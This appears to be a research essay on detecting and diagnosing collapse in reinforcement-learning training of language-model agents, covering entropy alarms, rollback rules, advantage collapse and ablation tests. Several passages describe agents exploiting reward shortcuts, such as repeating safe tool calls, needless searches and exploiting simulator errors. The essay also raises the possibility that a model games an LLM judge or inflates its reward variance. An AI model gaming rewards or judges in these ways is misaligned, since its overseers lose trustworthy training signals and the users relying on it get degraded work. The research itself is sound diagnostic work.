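Coverage and the repetition rate require only the logs that training already produces, so it makes sense to start with them. The same logs record how long episodes last and how often calls fail.

The next test makes irrelevant changes to the input. It needs only one decision per input, and no tool has to run. With 200 tasks and two samples from both the original and the changed input, it takes 800 model calls and gives the flip rate and both noise floors. Testing relevant changes takes no more computation, but someone has to write each pair of inputs and decide which action is right for it.

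Measuring regret usually takes the most compute because it requires complete episodes. With 200 tasks, four attempts at each and 30 turns per attempt, the agent and the baseline together make 48,000 model calls. The evaluator also has to run the tools and grade the results on the intended measure.

A bad result on a quick test is a reason to run the next one, but a good result doesn't rule out a problem. For example, an agent that always confuses search with the calculator has normal coverage and passes every rewording test. Any checkpoint that developers intend to keep therefore needs at least a small regret test. If grading is automatic and episodes are short, the regret test can come first.

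### Why thresholds need a healthy reference

No single value of these measures separates healthy agents from collapsed ones across tasks. A perfect policy has an effective number of 1.4 on the invented tasks, but the value would be 2 if half of those tasks were sums. Repetition also depends on the task, as when an agent adds ten slides in a row because the brief requires it.

Thresholds should come from measuring a healthy policy on the same tasks. This reference might be an expert model, an earlier checkpoint that scored well on the intended measure, or several training runs that ended well. Its sampling temperature, turn limit and number of episodes have to match those of the policy being tested, because each affects the measures. Developers need to test the reference on the intended measure first, or they may set the threshold from a policy that already has the fault they want to detect.

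A few healthy runs give only a rough limit. If the threshold is the most extreme value among n comparable healthy runs, the chance that one more healthy run will exceed it is

1 / (n + 1)

With five runs, the false-alarm rate is 17%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 runs, which few developers can afford for a large model. It is therefore better to treat a crossed threshold as a reason for more testing than as a conclusive result.

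No published protocol seems to combine coverage, changed inputs and regret, so the error rate of reading them together is unknown. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues observe that most measures of reasoning diversity capture variation within one input and miss shifts across inputs. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) plots entropy and performance for a reinforcement-learning agent in computer security, along with policy sharpness, which rises as the policy becomes over-confident, but that comparison doesn't include a changed-input test. The agent's entropy fell and its sharpness levelled off before performance collapsed, and the paper concludes that the fall in reward was a symptom of the policy's narrowing. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't rule out a common cause.

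### A collapsed checkpoint beside a healthy one

Wang's dark-room study compared a collapsed checkpoint with a healthy policy on the household game ALFWorld. Both had 1.7 billion parameters, and each played 12 episodes with identical software.

| Measure | Healthy policy | Collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that repeat the previous one | 21% | 93% |
| Locations visited per episode | 4.6 | 1.25 |
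| Entropy of the locations visited | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Invalid actions | 17.3% | 0.5% |

The collapsed agent averaged 1.25 locations per episode over 12 episodes, or 15 in total, so it stayed in a single location in at least nine of them.

The healthy agent had a higher rate of invalid actions than the collapsed agent because it tried things that the game didn't allow, while the collapsed agent kept to actions that reliably worked. The collapsed agent also wrote its predictions in the correct format every time, so a developer who monitored only formatting and failed calls would have preferred it. The slide agent's repeated reviews would also look good on these measures.

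Twelve episodes are a small sample, and the steps within an episode depend on one another, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The collapsed model also won none of its 140 test games, a regret of 17.9 points against the baseline of the same size. Together, the replay and the test games measure coverage and regret, but not how the agent responds to a different household task from the same starting position. The replay also compares a healthy policy with one that has already collapsed, so it provides little evidence of how early the measures would have detected the problem.

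### An early-warning rule

Wang built a warning rule for the training runs that paid an extra reward for correct predictions. The rule raises an alarm once all three of these conditions have occurred:

- the entropy of the model's output has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 95%
- episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length, or 47.5 of 50 steps

The rule looks back over the history of the run, because the conditions become true at different times.

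Entropy alone gave false alarms. It fell to 0.095 in one successful run, and to 0.04 in another run just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%. Entropy also commonly falls early in training, so most runs will probably meet the entropy condition at some point. Separating collapsing runs from healthy ones therefore depends mostly on prediction accuracy and episode length.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to 14 others. The rule detected all three that had collapsed. The warnings came 73 steps before the collapse in a run with eight attempts per group, 53 steps before in a run with a smaller extra reward, and 13 steps before in a run with 16 attempts per group. Wang dated each collapse from the first check at which the agent won at most two of 32 games and never recovered.

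The rule raised one alarm among the 11 healthy runs, on a run that rewarded the agent for its own stated confidence. That run never collapsed and matched its baseline during training, but it won only 38.6% of 140 games, compared with an average of 44.1% for three baseline runs. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the alarm may have been false or may have detected a real weakness.

These samples are too small to establish the rule's accuracy. At 95% confidence, three detections out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in 11 healthy runs with a false-alarm rate from under 1% to 41%. Only nine of those healthy runs are independent tests, because the other two helped motivate the rule. Wang did not score five collapses that finished later. The rule also does not apply to two collapses in which the agent learned to predict through a separate training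 objective instead of the reward, because episode length did not rise to the limit in those runs.

A warning before collapse may still come too late. Nothing Wang tried revived a collapsed agent. In one attempt, Wang removed the division by the standard deviation 70 steps after the first check with no successes, and the agent had no successes at any of the next 11 checks. Phasing out the extra reward early, while the agent was still improving, prevented collapse, and that run finished at 40.1%. The original 4-billion-parameter run began to decline around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. If the run with 16 attempts per group declined over a similar period, its 13-step warning came after the decline had started. Wang did not use the alarm to trigger any of the rescue attempts, so its value for saving a run is untested.

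The conditions also describe one kind of collapse. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for coding agents, documents a run that moved in the opposite direction. A 30-billion-parameter model was trained on 449 tasks. Over 29 logged steps, its reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in training and from 0.230 to 0.014 on separate validation tasks. Between steps 17 and 25, the number of turns per attempt dropped from 9 to 1, so the agent had almost stopped acting. Entropy rose from 0.134 in the first five steps to 0.230 in the last five.

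A rule that flags collapse only when entropy falls and episodes get longer would have missed this one. The cause is uncertain, but it was not a reward shortcut, because the training reward also fell. A more general rule would flag a run when episode length moves sharply towards either extreme.

### Rolling back when entropy falls and the score stalls

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, use a rule that also restores an earlier checkpoint. Their 9-billion-parameter agent answers research questions with web searches and image tools, and may use up to 75 turns. Let H̄(u) be the average entropy over the last w updates at update u, and ā(u) the average score for correct answers over the same window. The rule requires

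H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

for several checks in a row. The constants δ_H and δ_a set how large the fall in entropy must be and how flat the score must be. Tai and colleagues don't give their values with the definition.

Suppose δ_H is 0.10 and δ_a is 0.02. If entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.30 while the score rises from 0.41 to 0.42, both conditions hold. If the score rises to 0.50 instead, the fall in entropy counts as healthy specialisation under the rule. A language model produces the score by grading the final answers. The score excludes the training reward's penalties for habits such as repeated searches, so an agent can't appear to improve merely by avoiding those penalties.

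When the rule triggers, the software restores the model and the optimiser from before the collapse. It then raises the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowers the learning rate by a quarter. Restoring an earlier checkpoint means training no longer has to revive a collapsed policy, which Wang's rescues failed to do.

Tai and colleagues report one rescue, in which training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation than the original continuation. The evidence is limited because the rescue changed the checkpoint, the entropy bonus and the learning rate at the same time. Part of the gain could also come from extra turns, unless the original run was validated with the same turn limit. The resumed run scored 42.3% at step 25 with a 75-turn limit, while the agent scored 35.7% on the same benchmark with a 50-turn limit.

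Because the rule requires a flat score, it can miss a rapid fall. The slide agent's deck quality fell from 0.724 to zero in 100 steps. With a short window, that change would have been larger than any reasonable δ_a, so the rule would not have triggered during the decline. By the time quality levelled off at zero, entropy might have stopped falling, in which case the rule would not have triggered then either. Removing the absolute value and requiring only that the score has not risen by more than δ_a would cover both a stall and a fall.

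The choice of score matters as much, and a rollback rule needs one as close as possible to the intended measure. The slide agent's training reward rose throughout the collapse, so a rule based on that reward would have counted the loss of variety as progress. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

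### Groups with identical rewards

The share of groups with identical rewards shows how often GRPO has nothing to learn from. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this the advantage collapse rate:

ACR = (number of groups with a reward standard deviation below τ) / (number of groups)

They set τ to a millionth. The calculation is nearly free because GRPO already computes the standard deviations.

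On mathematics problems, He and colleagues found that 28% to 45% of training batches gave no learning signal. Across 245 training runs, this rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy, and higher rates predicted lower accuracy. But those runs combined five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. A small model on hard problems will have many groups in which every attempt fails, and will also finish with low accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the rate can be used to tell which of two similar runs is about to collapse.

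The rate also rises when an agent succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G independent attempts has identical rewards with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this is 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and less than 1% when p is 0.5.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 59% of the steps in one mathematics run produced groups with identical rewards, and that the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The share could have risen because the model got better at the problems, though the paper presents the rise as a failure that the model doesn't outgrow. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found evidence that improvement has this effect in agents that operate phone screens. After training, the groups with little variation were most concentrated near an average reward of 1, where every attempt succeeds.

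Counting failed and successful groups separately removes the ambiguity. In Wang's healthy runs, the share of groups in which every attempt failed fell to about 25%, while in the collapsing runs it reached 100%.

The count should use task outcomes instead of the total reward. Wang's extra reward differed slightly between failed attempts, so a group of four failures could have a standard deviation of 0.014. That is far above the threshold of a millionth, so the formula would count the group as useful even though it contained no information about the task.

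Identical rewards can also come from identical behaviour, as *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes for agents that call tools over several turns. When a policy strongly favours one sequence of calls, every attempt in a group may follow it and earn the same reward. Comparing the calls within each group shows whether the agent is repeating itself, which suggests that the policy has narrowed, or failing in several different ways, which may only mean that the task is too hard.

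Some remedies change what the rate means. He et al. add artificial reward values to these groups so that the standard deviation is no longer zero. With four failed attempts and one artificial reward of 0.1, each real attempt gets an advantage of −0.5, so the update discourages all four equally. He et al. report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points, so the method may help training, but developers who use it should still calculate the rate from the real rewards.

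### Entropy that rises and falls in cycles

Monitoring entropy is harder for agents than for models that answer in a single turn. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* found that entropy often falls, rises sharply and then subsides several times in one agent training run. The pattern appeared on ALFWorld and WebShop with both GRPO and GiGPO, a related method that also compares individual steps.

Entropy falls at first because the agent learns to write valid tool calls, which rules out many malformed outputs. It then rises when updates against failed attempts also make similar successful ones less probable. As attempts become more varied, this interference weakens and training can reinforce the successful ones again. The policy then concentrates on them, attempts become similar again, and the cycle repeats.

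The rises in entropy often came with stalled or falling rewards. In the paper's analysis of 1,024 attempts at various checkpoints, the agent duplicated more sentences during these periods and more often chose product features that did not appear on the shop's page. These habits could persist after entropy fell and build up over several cycles. High entropy therefore did not mean that the agent was exploring usefully.

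The paper tested this explanation by adding a training objective that pushes the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts apart. The objective raised ALFWorld accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. For a Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to zero under GRPO, it brought the rate to 79.7%. Both results fit the proposed mechanism, but an added objective could also stabilise training in other ways.

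Cycles in entropy would make the rollback rule unreliable. The rule would do nothing while entropy was rising, even if the score had stalled, and could then trigger while entropy was falling, when training might be about to recover. Requiring several checks in a row helps only if those checks span more than the falling part of a cycle.

Other training signals have similar limits. *RAGEN* (2025) tracked the spread of rewards as an early sign of collapse, but in one Sokoban run the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no early warning. The paper also found that sudden spikes in gradient size accompanied collapses that did not reverse.

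Averages over a whole episode can hide changes that occur only after tool calls. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) recommends monitoring the text before and after a tool's result separately. It measures how far each token's probability has moved from a reference policy and tracks the 95th percentile of these changes. If the average change stays at 0.01 for 900 tokens before a tool call but grows from 0.01 to 0.10 for the 100 tokens after it, the overall average rises only from 0.010 to 0.019. Microsoft saw this kind of growth after tool calls in small experiments while loss, reward and entropy stayed stable, but its evidence is qualitative and gives no general threshold.

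### How often to check

Each training signal misses some collapses, so an alarm is most useful for triggering a test of the current checkpoint. The test can include a fixed set of relevant changes and a small measurement of regret, neither of which depends on whether entropy is rising or falling.

The interval between checks limits how much warning any alarm can give. Wang's agents played validation games every five steps, so a 13-step warning left time for two or three more checks before the collapse. With a check every 50 steps, the whole warning period could fall between two checks. Frequent checkpoints also reduce the work lost to a false alarm. After the fifth step, Tai and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes per step generating attempts, so returning to a checkpoint five steps back would discard about two hours of that work, and returning 50 steps would discard about 21 hours.

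## Testing whether the reward is the cause

The measures can show that an agent has collapsed, but several causes produce the same results. Imagine two slide-making agents that call `review_deck` on every turn. One learned the habit because reviews earn safe reward. The other lost its ability to write any other call after a series of faulty updates. Both have an effective number of tools of 1, a follow rate of zero and the same regret. Changing the reward would address the cause only in the first agent. Developers need to change something and train again to find out which kind of agent they have.

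### Rival causes

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shortcut | The part of the reward that the habit earns | The habit disappears and the intended measure rises |
| Unstable training method | The update rule, with the same reward | Training stays healthy although the reward is the same |
| Weak ability | The starting model, or the difficulty of the tasks | A better start or easier tasks prevent the collapse |
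| A task that needs few actions | The test tasks, with no retraining | The agent uses other tools once the tasks require them |

Weak ability and the reward can both contribute to a habit. For example, an inexperienced agent that fails at most slide calls can earn more reward by making a safe call instead. One way to check ability is to train the agent directly on the intended measure, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their simulated traffic. If the agent then does well, it was able to learn the task.

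### Changing one part and retraining

To test the cause, developers train two versions from a checkpoint saved before the decline. The versions differ only in one suspected part, and both train for the same number of steps with several random seeds. Developers then repeat the measures on both versions and compare their scores on the intended measure. Writing down the expected result before the test helps, because almost any outcome can seem to fit a theory afterwards.

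Suppose every run of the original version collapses and every run of the changed version stays healthy. If the change made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 10 experiments with three runs of each version, and once in 35 with four runs of each.

If only some of the original runs collapse, the test needs more seeds. Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter household agent three times with a separate objective for predicting its next observation. Two runs ended with no successes, and the other won 85.0% of its test games. If two thirds of runs collapse, a repair with no effect has a one-in-three chance of looking successful after a single run.

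Kumar and Arunachalam suspected that the missing KL penalty, the 0.01 bonus and the groups of two contributed to the slide agent's collapse. Developers could test each factor by training the original version and three variants from step 200, changing one factor in each variant. With four seeds per version and 100 steps per run, this would take 1,600 training steps, compared with 1,000 for the run that collapsed.

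If changing the reward doesn't stop the collapse, the reward may still be the cause. For example, if developers removed only the 0.01 bonus, a review would still score better than a failed call. A more informative change would penalise a repeated review of an unchanged deck as much as a failed call. Changing one part at a time can also miss a cause when either of two parts is enough to produce the collapse, because the other part remains.

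### What stopped the dark-room collapse

Wang's main experiment tested two suspected causes by including or removing each, in all four combinations. One was the small extra reward for correct predictions, and the other was GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the coefficient meant to keep that reward small. Another version kept both but dropped every group in which all attempts failed.

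| Extra reward | Division by standard deviation | Success in late training | Success in 140 test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Yes | Yes, but all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| No (baseline) | Yes | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| No | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |

The late-training figures average the last six checks, each of 32 games. The extra reward lowered success by 48.5 points with the division and by 1.0 point without it. Neither the extra reward nor the division did serious harm alone, so the collapse required both. The 140-game tests support the same conclusion, with losses of 42.2 points with the division and 5.0 points without it.

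Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, which fits the explanation that the division turns tiny differences between failed attempts into large advantages. It discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step. With this repair, the success rate was about 10 points below the baseline's in late training but about 2 points below in the longer test, so it is uncertain how much the lost data hurt performance.

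Most versions had only one run, and a success rate from 140 games has a margin of error of about 8 points. These results are too imprecise to rank the healthy versions, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.7% and 52.9%. The collapse also recurred with a second seed. In the small version of WebShop, removing the division raised success from 1.0% to 59.4%, close to the baseline's 60.4%.

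Wang also tried the extra reward with other training methods. GiGPO, which also divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed to zero. Three methods without that division did not collapse:

- PPO reached 37.5%.
- RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, reached 40.6%, against 44.8% without the extra reward.
- REINFORCE++, which scales advantages over the whole batch, reached 48.4%, against 55.2% without it.

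Another control tested whether the collapse depended on the agent exploiting the extra reward or whether any disturbance of that size would cause it. Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied by the same amount but that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never became stuck at zero. Noise therefore caused some of the damage, but complete collapse seems to require a reward the agent can learn to earn. This control was run only once, but the method would suit other suspected shortcuts because it keeps the size of the reward and removes the opportunity to exploit it.

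### Why late repairs are poor tests

Removing the division reduced the size of the advantages for Wang's collapsed agent from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, as intended, but it came too late to help. Every attempt was already failing and earning the same task reward, so the updates contained no information about how to succeed.

Phasing out the extra reward worked only when it finished early. In a slower version, the agent began to decline around step 57, when the reward's coefficient had fallen from 0.1 to about 0.068. The agent did not recover, even though the coefficient was below 0.01 for roughly the last 30 steps.

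If a behavior continues after developers remove the reward they suspect, that is only weak evidence that the reward didn't cause it. If they removed the bonus from the slide agent's training at step 1,000 and it kept reviewing empty decks, the bonus could still have started the habit. To test this, they would need to resume training without the bonus from a copy saved at step 200, when the agent still made slides.

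### Penalising unnecessary tool calls

Yang and colleagues changed the reward for the agents that had learned to search whenever they saw an irrelevant cue. The new version subtracts 0.5 for every unnecessary tool call from the original reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

r_total = r_task − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

GPT-5 Nano, a smaller language model, classifies calls as necessary or unnecessary. It receives the question, the name of the tool and the text of the call. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, so even a well-written search query on a mathematics problem should count as unnecessary.

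With the new reward, search rates on mathematics problems containing the cue fell from 9.5–40.1% to at most 0.3% across the three cues and two problem sets. Accuracy on these problems rose in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 10.2 points. In the training data, the cue still appeared on every factual question and on no mathematics problem, so the new reward prevented the habit without removing the misleading pattern.

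The original reward was only part of the cause. With the answer instruction as the cue, the habit also largely disappeared when Yang and colleagues weakened the link between the cue and factual questions. To develop the habit, the agent needed both a misleading pattern in its data and a reward that did not discourage needless searches.

The published tests of the repaired agents cover only mathematics, where the best search rate is close to zero, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would get the same result. Testing the repaired agents on factual questions would show whether they still search. Accuracy on one set of such questions was 25.4% before reinforcement learning and 55.2% after training without a cue, so an agent that no longer searched would probably lose much of that gain.

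Whether the repair works also depends on how often the judge wrongly rejects a search. Suppose an agent needs three searches to raise its chance of a correct answer from 30% to 60%. If the judge wrongly rejects each search with probability e, and each rejection carries a penalty of 0.5, the average penalty is 3 × 0.5 × e, or 1.5e. Searching stops being worthwhile when this exceeds the gain of 0.3, so an error rate above 20% would teach the agent not to search. If one search were enough, the limit would be 60%, so the judge's errors discourage tool use most on tasks that require many calls.

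Yang and colleagues don't report how often the judge agrees with human reviewers, and they trained each version with only one seed. An agent could also learn to exploit the judge's score by phrasing its calls so that they look necessary. Developers could check for this by having people review a sample of calls from late in training, including calls the judge accepted.

### Discarding tasks with little reward variance

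A repair can also leave the reward alone and change which tasks the agent learns from. Wang and colleagues do this in *RAGEN-2* by discarding tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. Their filter calculates the variance of the rewards for each task, sorts the tasks from highest to lowest, and keeps the smallest number k that satisfies

V_1 + … + V_k ≥ ρ × (V_1 + … + V_P)

Here V_1 is the highest variance, P is the number of tasks in the batch, and ρ is the share of the total variance to keep, often 0.9. Suppose eight tasks have variances of 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, which total 10. With ρ = 0.9, the filter keeps the first two tasks, because their variances add up to 9, and discards the other six.

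Wang and colleagues compared training with and without the filter across several algorithms, models and tasks. Success rose in 30 of 40 comparisons, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 2. For models tested on all four main tasks, the average gain ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 points. A vision-language model tested on two games gained 29.8 points with text input and 35.8 with images, mostly because of the navigation game FrozenLake. These figures use the highest score reached during training, so they don't necessarily mean that performance was more stable at the end.

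The filter also made training steps 26% to 41% faster on the puzzle game Sokoban, because fewer attempts entered the update. But using more tasks with fewer attempts at each may be a simpler way to get part of the filter's benefit. With 8 tasks and 16 attempts at each, filtering raised Sokoban success from 15.6% to 23.6%. An unfiltered run with one attempt at each of 128 different tasks also reached 23.6%. GRPO can't use this approach because it needs several attempts at each task.

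Another comparison used all the tasks but only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. This raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8%, but lowered the measure of how much the reasoning depended on the input from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering by task instead raised success to 23.6% and the measure to 1.80. An intervention can therefore improve success while making this warning sign worse.

The filter works best when variance differs a lot between tasks. In two Sokoban settings where the standard deviation of the variances was 1.16 and 1.29 times their mean, filtering added 3.2 and 4.6 points. In a FrozenLake setting where the ratio was 0.33, filtering lowered performance by 5.0 points. Developers can calculate this ratio from one batch before training, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

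Filtering by variance would not remove a reward shortcut. If half the attempts at a task exploit a loophole, the training reward for that task varies widely, so the filter is likely to keep the task. Wang and colleagues also warn that a capable model might inflate its reward variance to influence which tasks remain.

The filter would have given the dark-room agents only partial protection. A group with one success in four attempts has a reward variance of about 25, because the reward for success is 10. A group with no successes and prediction rewards of 0.05, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 has a variance of about 0.0003. The filter would discard such low-variance groups as long as the batch contained a few successes. Once every attempt failed, the small differences in prediction reward would be the only variance left, and the filter would keep most of the groups. Calculating variance from task success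 alone would avoid this.

### Removing actions that exploit a simulator

An agent trained in a simulator can earn reward from the simulator's errors. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) describe a medical simulator that restricts the actions most likely to cause this problem. They built it from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has 716 states and 25 actions, each a combination of doses of two treatments. The reward for an episode is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. The simulator is for comparing algorithms, not for guiding medical care.

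The simulator estimates the effect of each action from what happened to real patients, so estimates for rare actions are unreliable. Suppose an action leads directly to survival 78% of the time, and the records contain only six uses of it. There is a 23% chance that all six patients survived, which would make the action look perfect. With ten such actions, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 92%. An algorithm that searches for the highest reward will tend to find an action like this.

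Choudhary and colleagues therefore permit an action in a state only if it was used there more than 20 times in the records. Earlier work used a threshold of 5. With 21 uses of each action, the chance that at least one of the ten looks perfect falls to about 5%.

Developers could test whether a policy relied on such errors by training it with and without the rare actions. They would also need a control that removes the same number of actions at random, because having fewer choices can itself lower the score. If the policy's score depends on a few lucky estimates, removing the rare actions should lower it more than the average random removal does. The score should also vary more between random removals, since only some would remove the lucky actions.

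Restricting actions can make coverage misleading. In this simulator, picking an excluded action has the same result as picking a permitted one at random. An agent that always chose the same excluded action would have an effective number of 1, yet its patients would receive randomly varied treatment.

The range of possible scores is also narrow. Random treatment gives a survival rate of 0.78 and the best policy gives 0.88, so an agent that reaches 0.80 has a regret of only 0.08 but has achieved a fifth of the possible improvement over random treatment.

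### Collapse without a reward shortcut

A training method can fail even when it rewards correct answers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied language models trained with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. In one run, the probability the model gave to correct attempts fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, that probability dropped sharply, the gradients became very large and the reward began to fall.

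They measured this effect one update at a time. For each question, they sampled eight attempts, kept the question only if some attempts were correct and others were not, and applied a single GRPO update. They then calculated the average change in the log-probability of the correct attempts:

Δ = average over correct attempts of [ln π_new(attempt) − ln π_old(attempt)]

They restored the original weights before testing the next question. A successful update should make Δ positive, but between steps 120 and 140 it was negative for more than half of the questions.

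The problem arises because failed attempts often contain good actions. By step 140, about 60% of the failed attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt's search. If one of four attempts succeeds, the advantages are about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If all four begin with equally good searches, the advantages for those searches sum to zero. The failed attempts can then make a good search less likely, as *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* also describes, especially if the failed attempts' searches had improbable wording.

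Measuring action coverage would probably have missed this failure, which was a collapse in performance rather than policy collapse. The share of valid searches and the length of responses stayed almost constant, and entropy rose before the collapse instead of falling. The models eventually produced nonsensical text.

Deng and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and added a penalty to the training objective. The penalty applies only when an action in an attempt becomes less probable overall, and only to the tokens responsible. It stabilised training and improved performance over ordinary GRPO by 45.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are relative, so a 45.2% improvement would raise a score of 30% to about 44%. Because the reward stayed the same, the result suggests that the update rule was the main problem.

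In other cases the reward contributes to a collapse without offering a shortcut. In the auctions in *Zero Collapse*, for example, the reward jumps at certain points. In a simplified version, suppose an item is worth 1 to the agent and the highest rival bid is 0.50. A winning bid of 0.60 earns 0.40 and one of 0.51 earns 0.49, so training pushes the bid down, but any bid below 0.50 earns nothing.

If one large update moves the agent's average bid to 0.30, and its bids vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will win only about once in 30,000 attempts. Nearly every batch then contains only zero rewards, so the agent gets no signal to bid higher. Developers could test the causes by lowering the learning rate with the same reward, then by smoothing the jump in the reward with the original learning rate. If each change prevents the collapse on its own, the failure required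 both a sudden drop in reward and an update large enough to move the agent's bids past it.

### Repairs that restore variety but not the task

A bonus for varied actions can make a collapsed agent look healthier while leaving its reward shortcut in place. Suppose the training objective adds β times the entropy of the agent's actions to its average reward. The policy that maximises this objective is

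π(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Σ exp(r(b)/β)

where r(a) is the average reward of action a and the sum runs over all the actions b. Suppose the slide agent has five safe tools that always earn 0.01 without changing the deck, and one productive tool that earns 0.004 on average because the agent still uses it badly. With β at 0.01, the productive tool gets about 10% of the calls and the safe tools share the other 90%. The effective number of tools is 5.9 out of a possible 6, but nine calls in ten do nothing for the deck.

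The bonus might still help by giving the agent practice. If the agent improved until the productive tool earned 0.076 on average, the same formula would give that tool 99% of the calls. But the bonus can't fix a reward that still favours useless calls once the agent is skilled. Removing the reward for calls that change nothing addresses that problem directly.

The evidence that increasing diversity helps is mixed. The orchestrator's diversity reward came with higher accuracy, so at least some of the added variety was useful. In *RAGEN-2*, however, changing the entropy bonus mostly changed how much the reasoning varied within a task and did little to make it depend on the task. Too much entropy made training unstable, and performance collapsed.

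A repair may improve the intended measure for a different reason than its designers expected. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter household agent to predict its next observation, using a separate training objective instead of the reward. The agent won 68.6% of its 140 test games, compared with 42.9% for the baseline. The predictions didn't need to be correct, since an agent trained on predictions shuffled between situations won 81.4%, and one trained on random words won 87.1%. Extra computation does not explain the gains either, because repeating the ordinary updates without an added objective gave only 48.6%. Without the shuffled and random versions, the experiment would have seemed to confirm that the agent improved because predicting the game taught it how the game worked.
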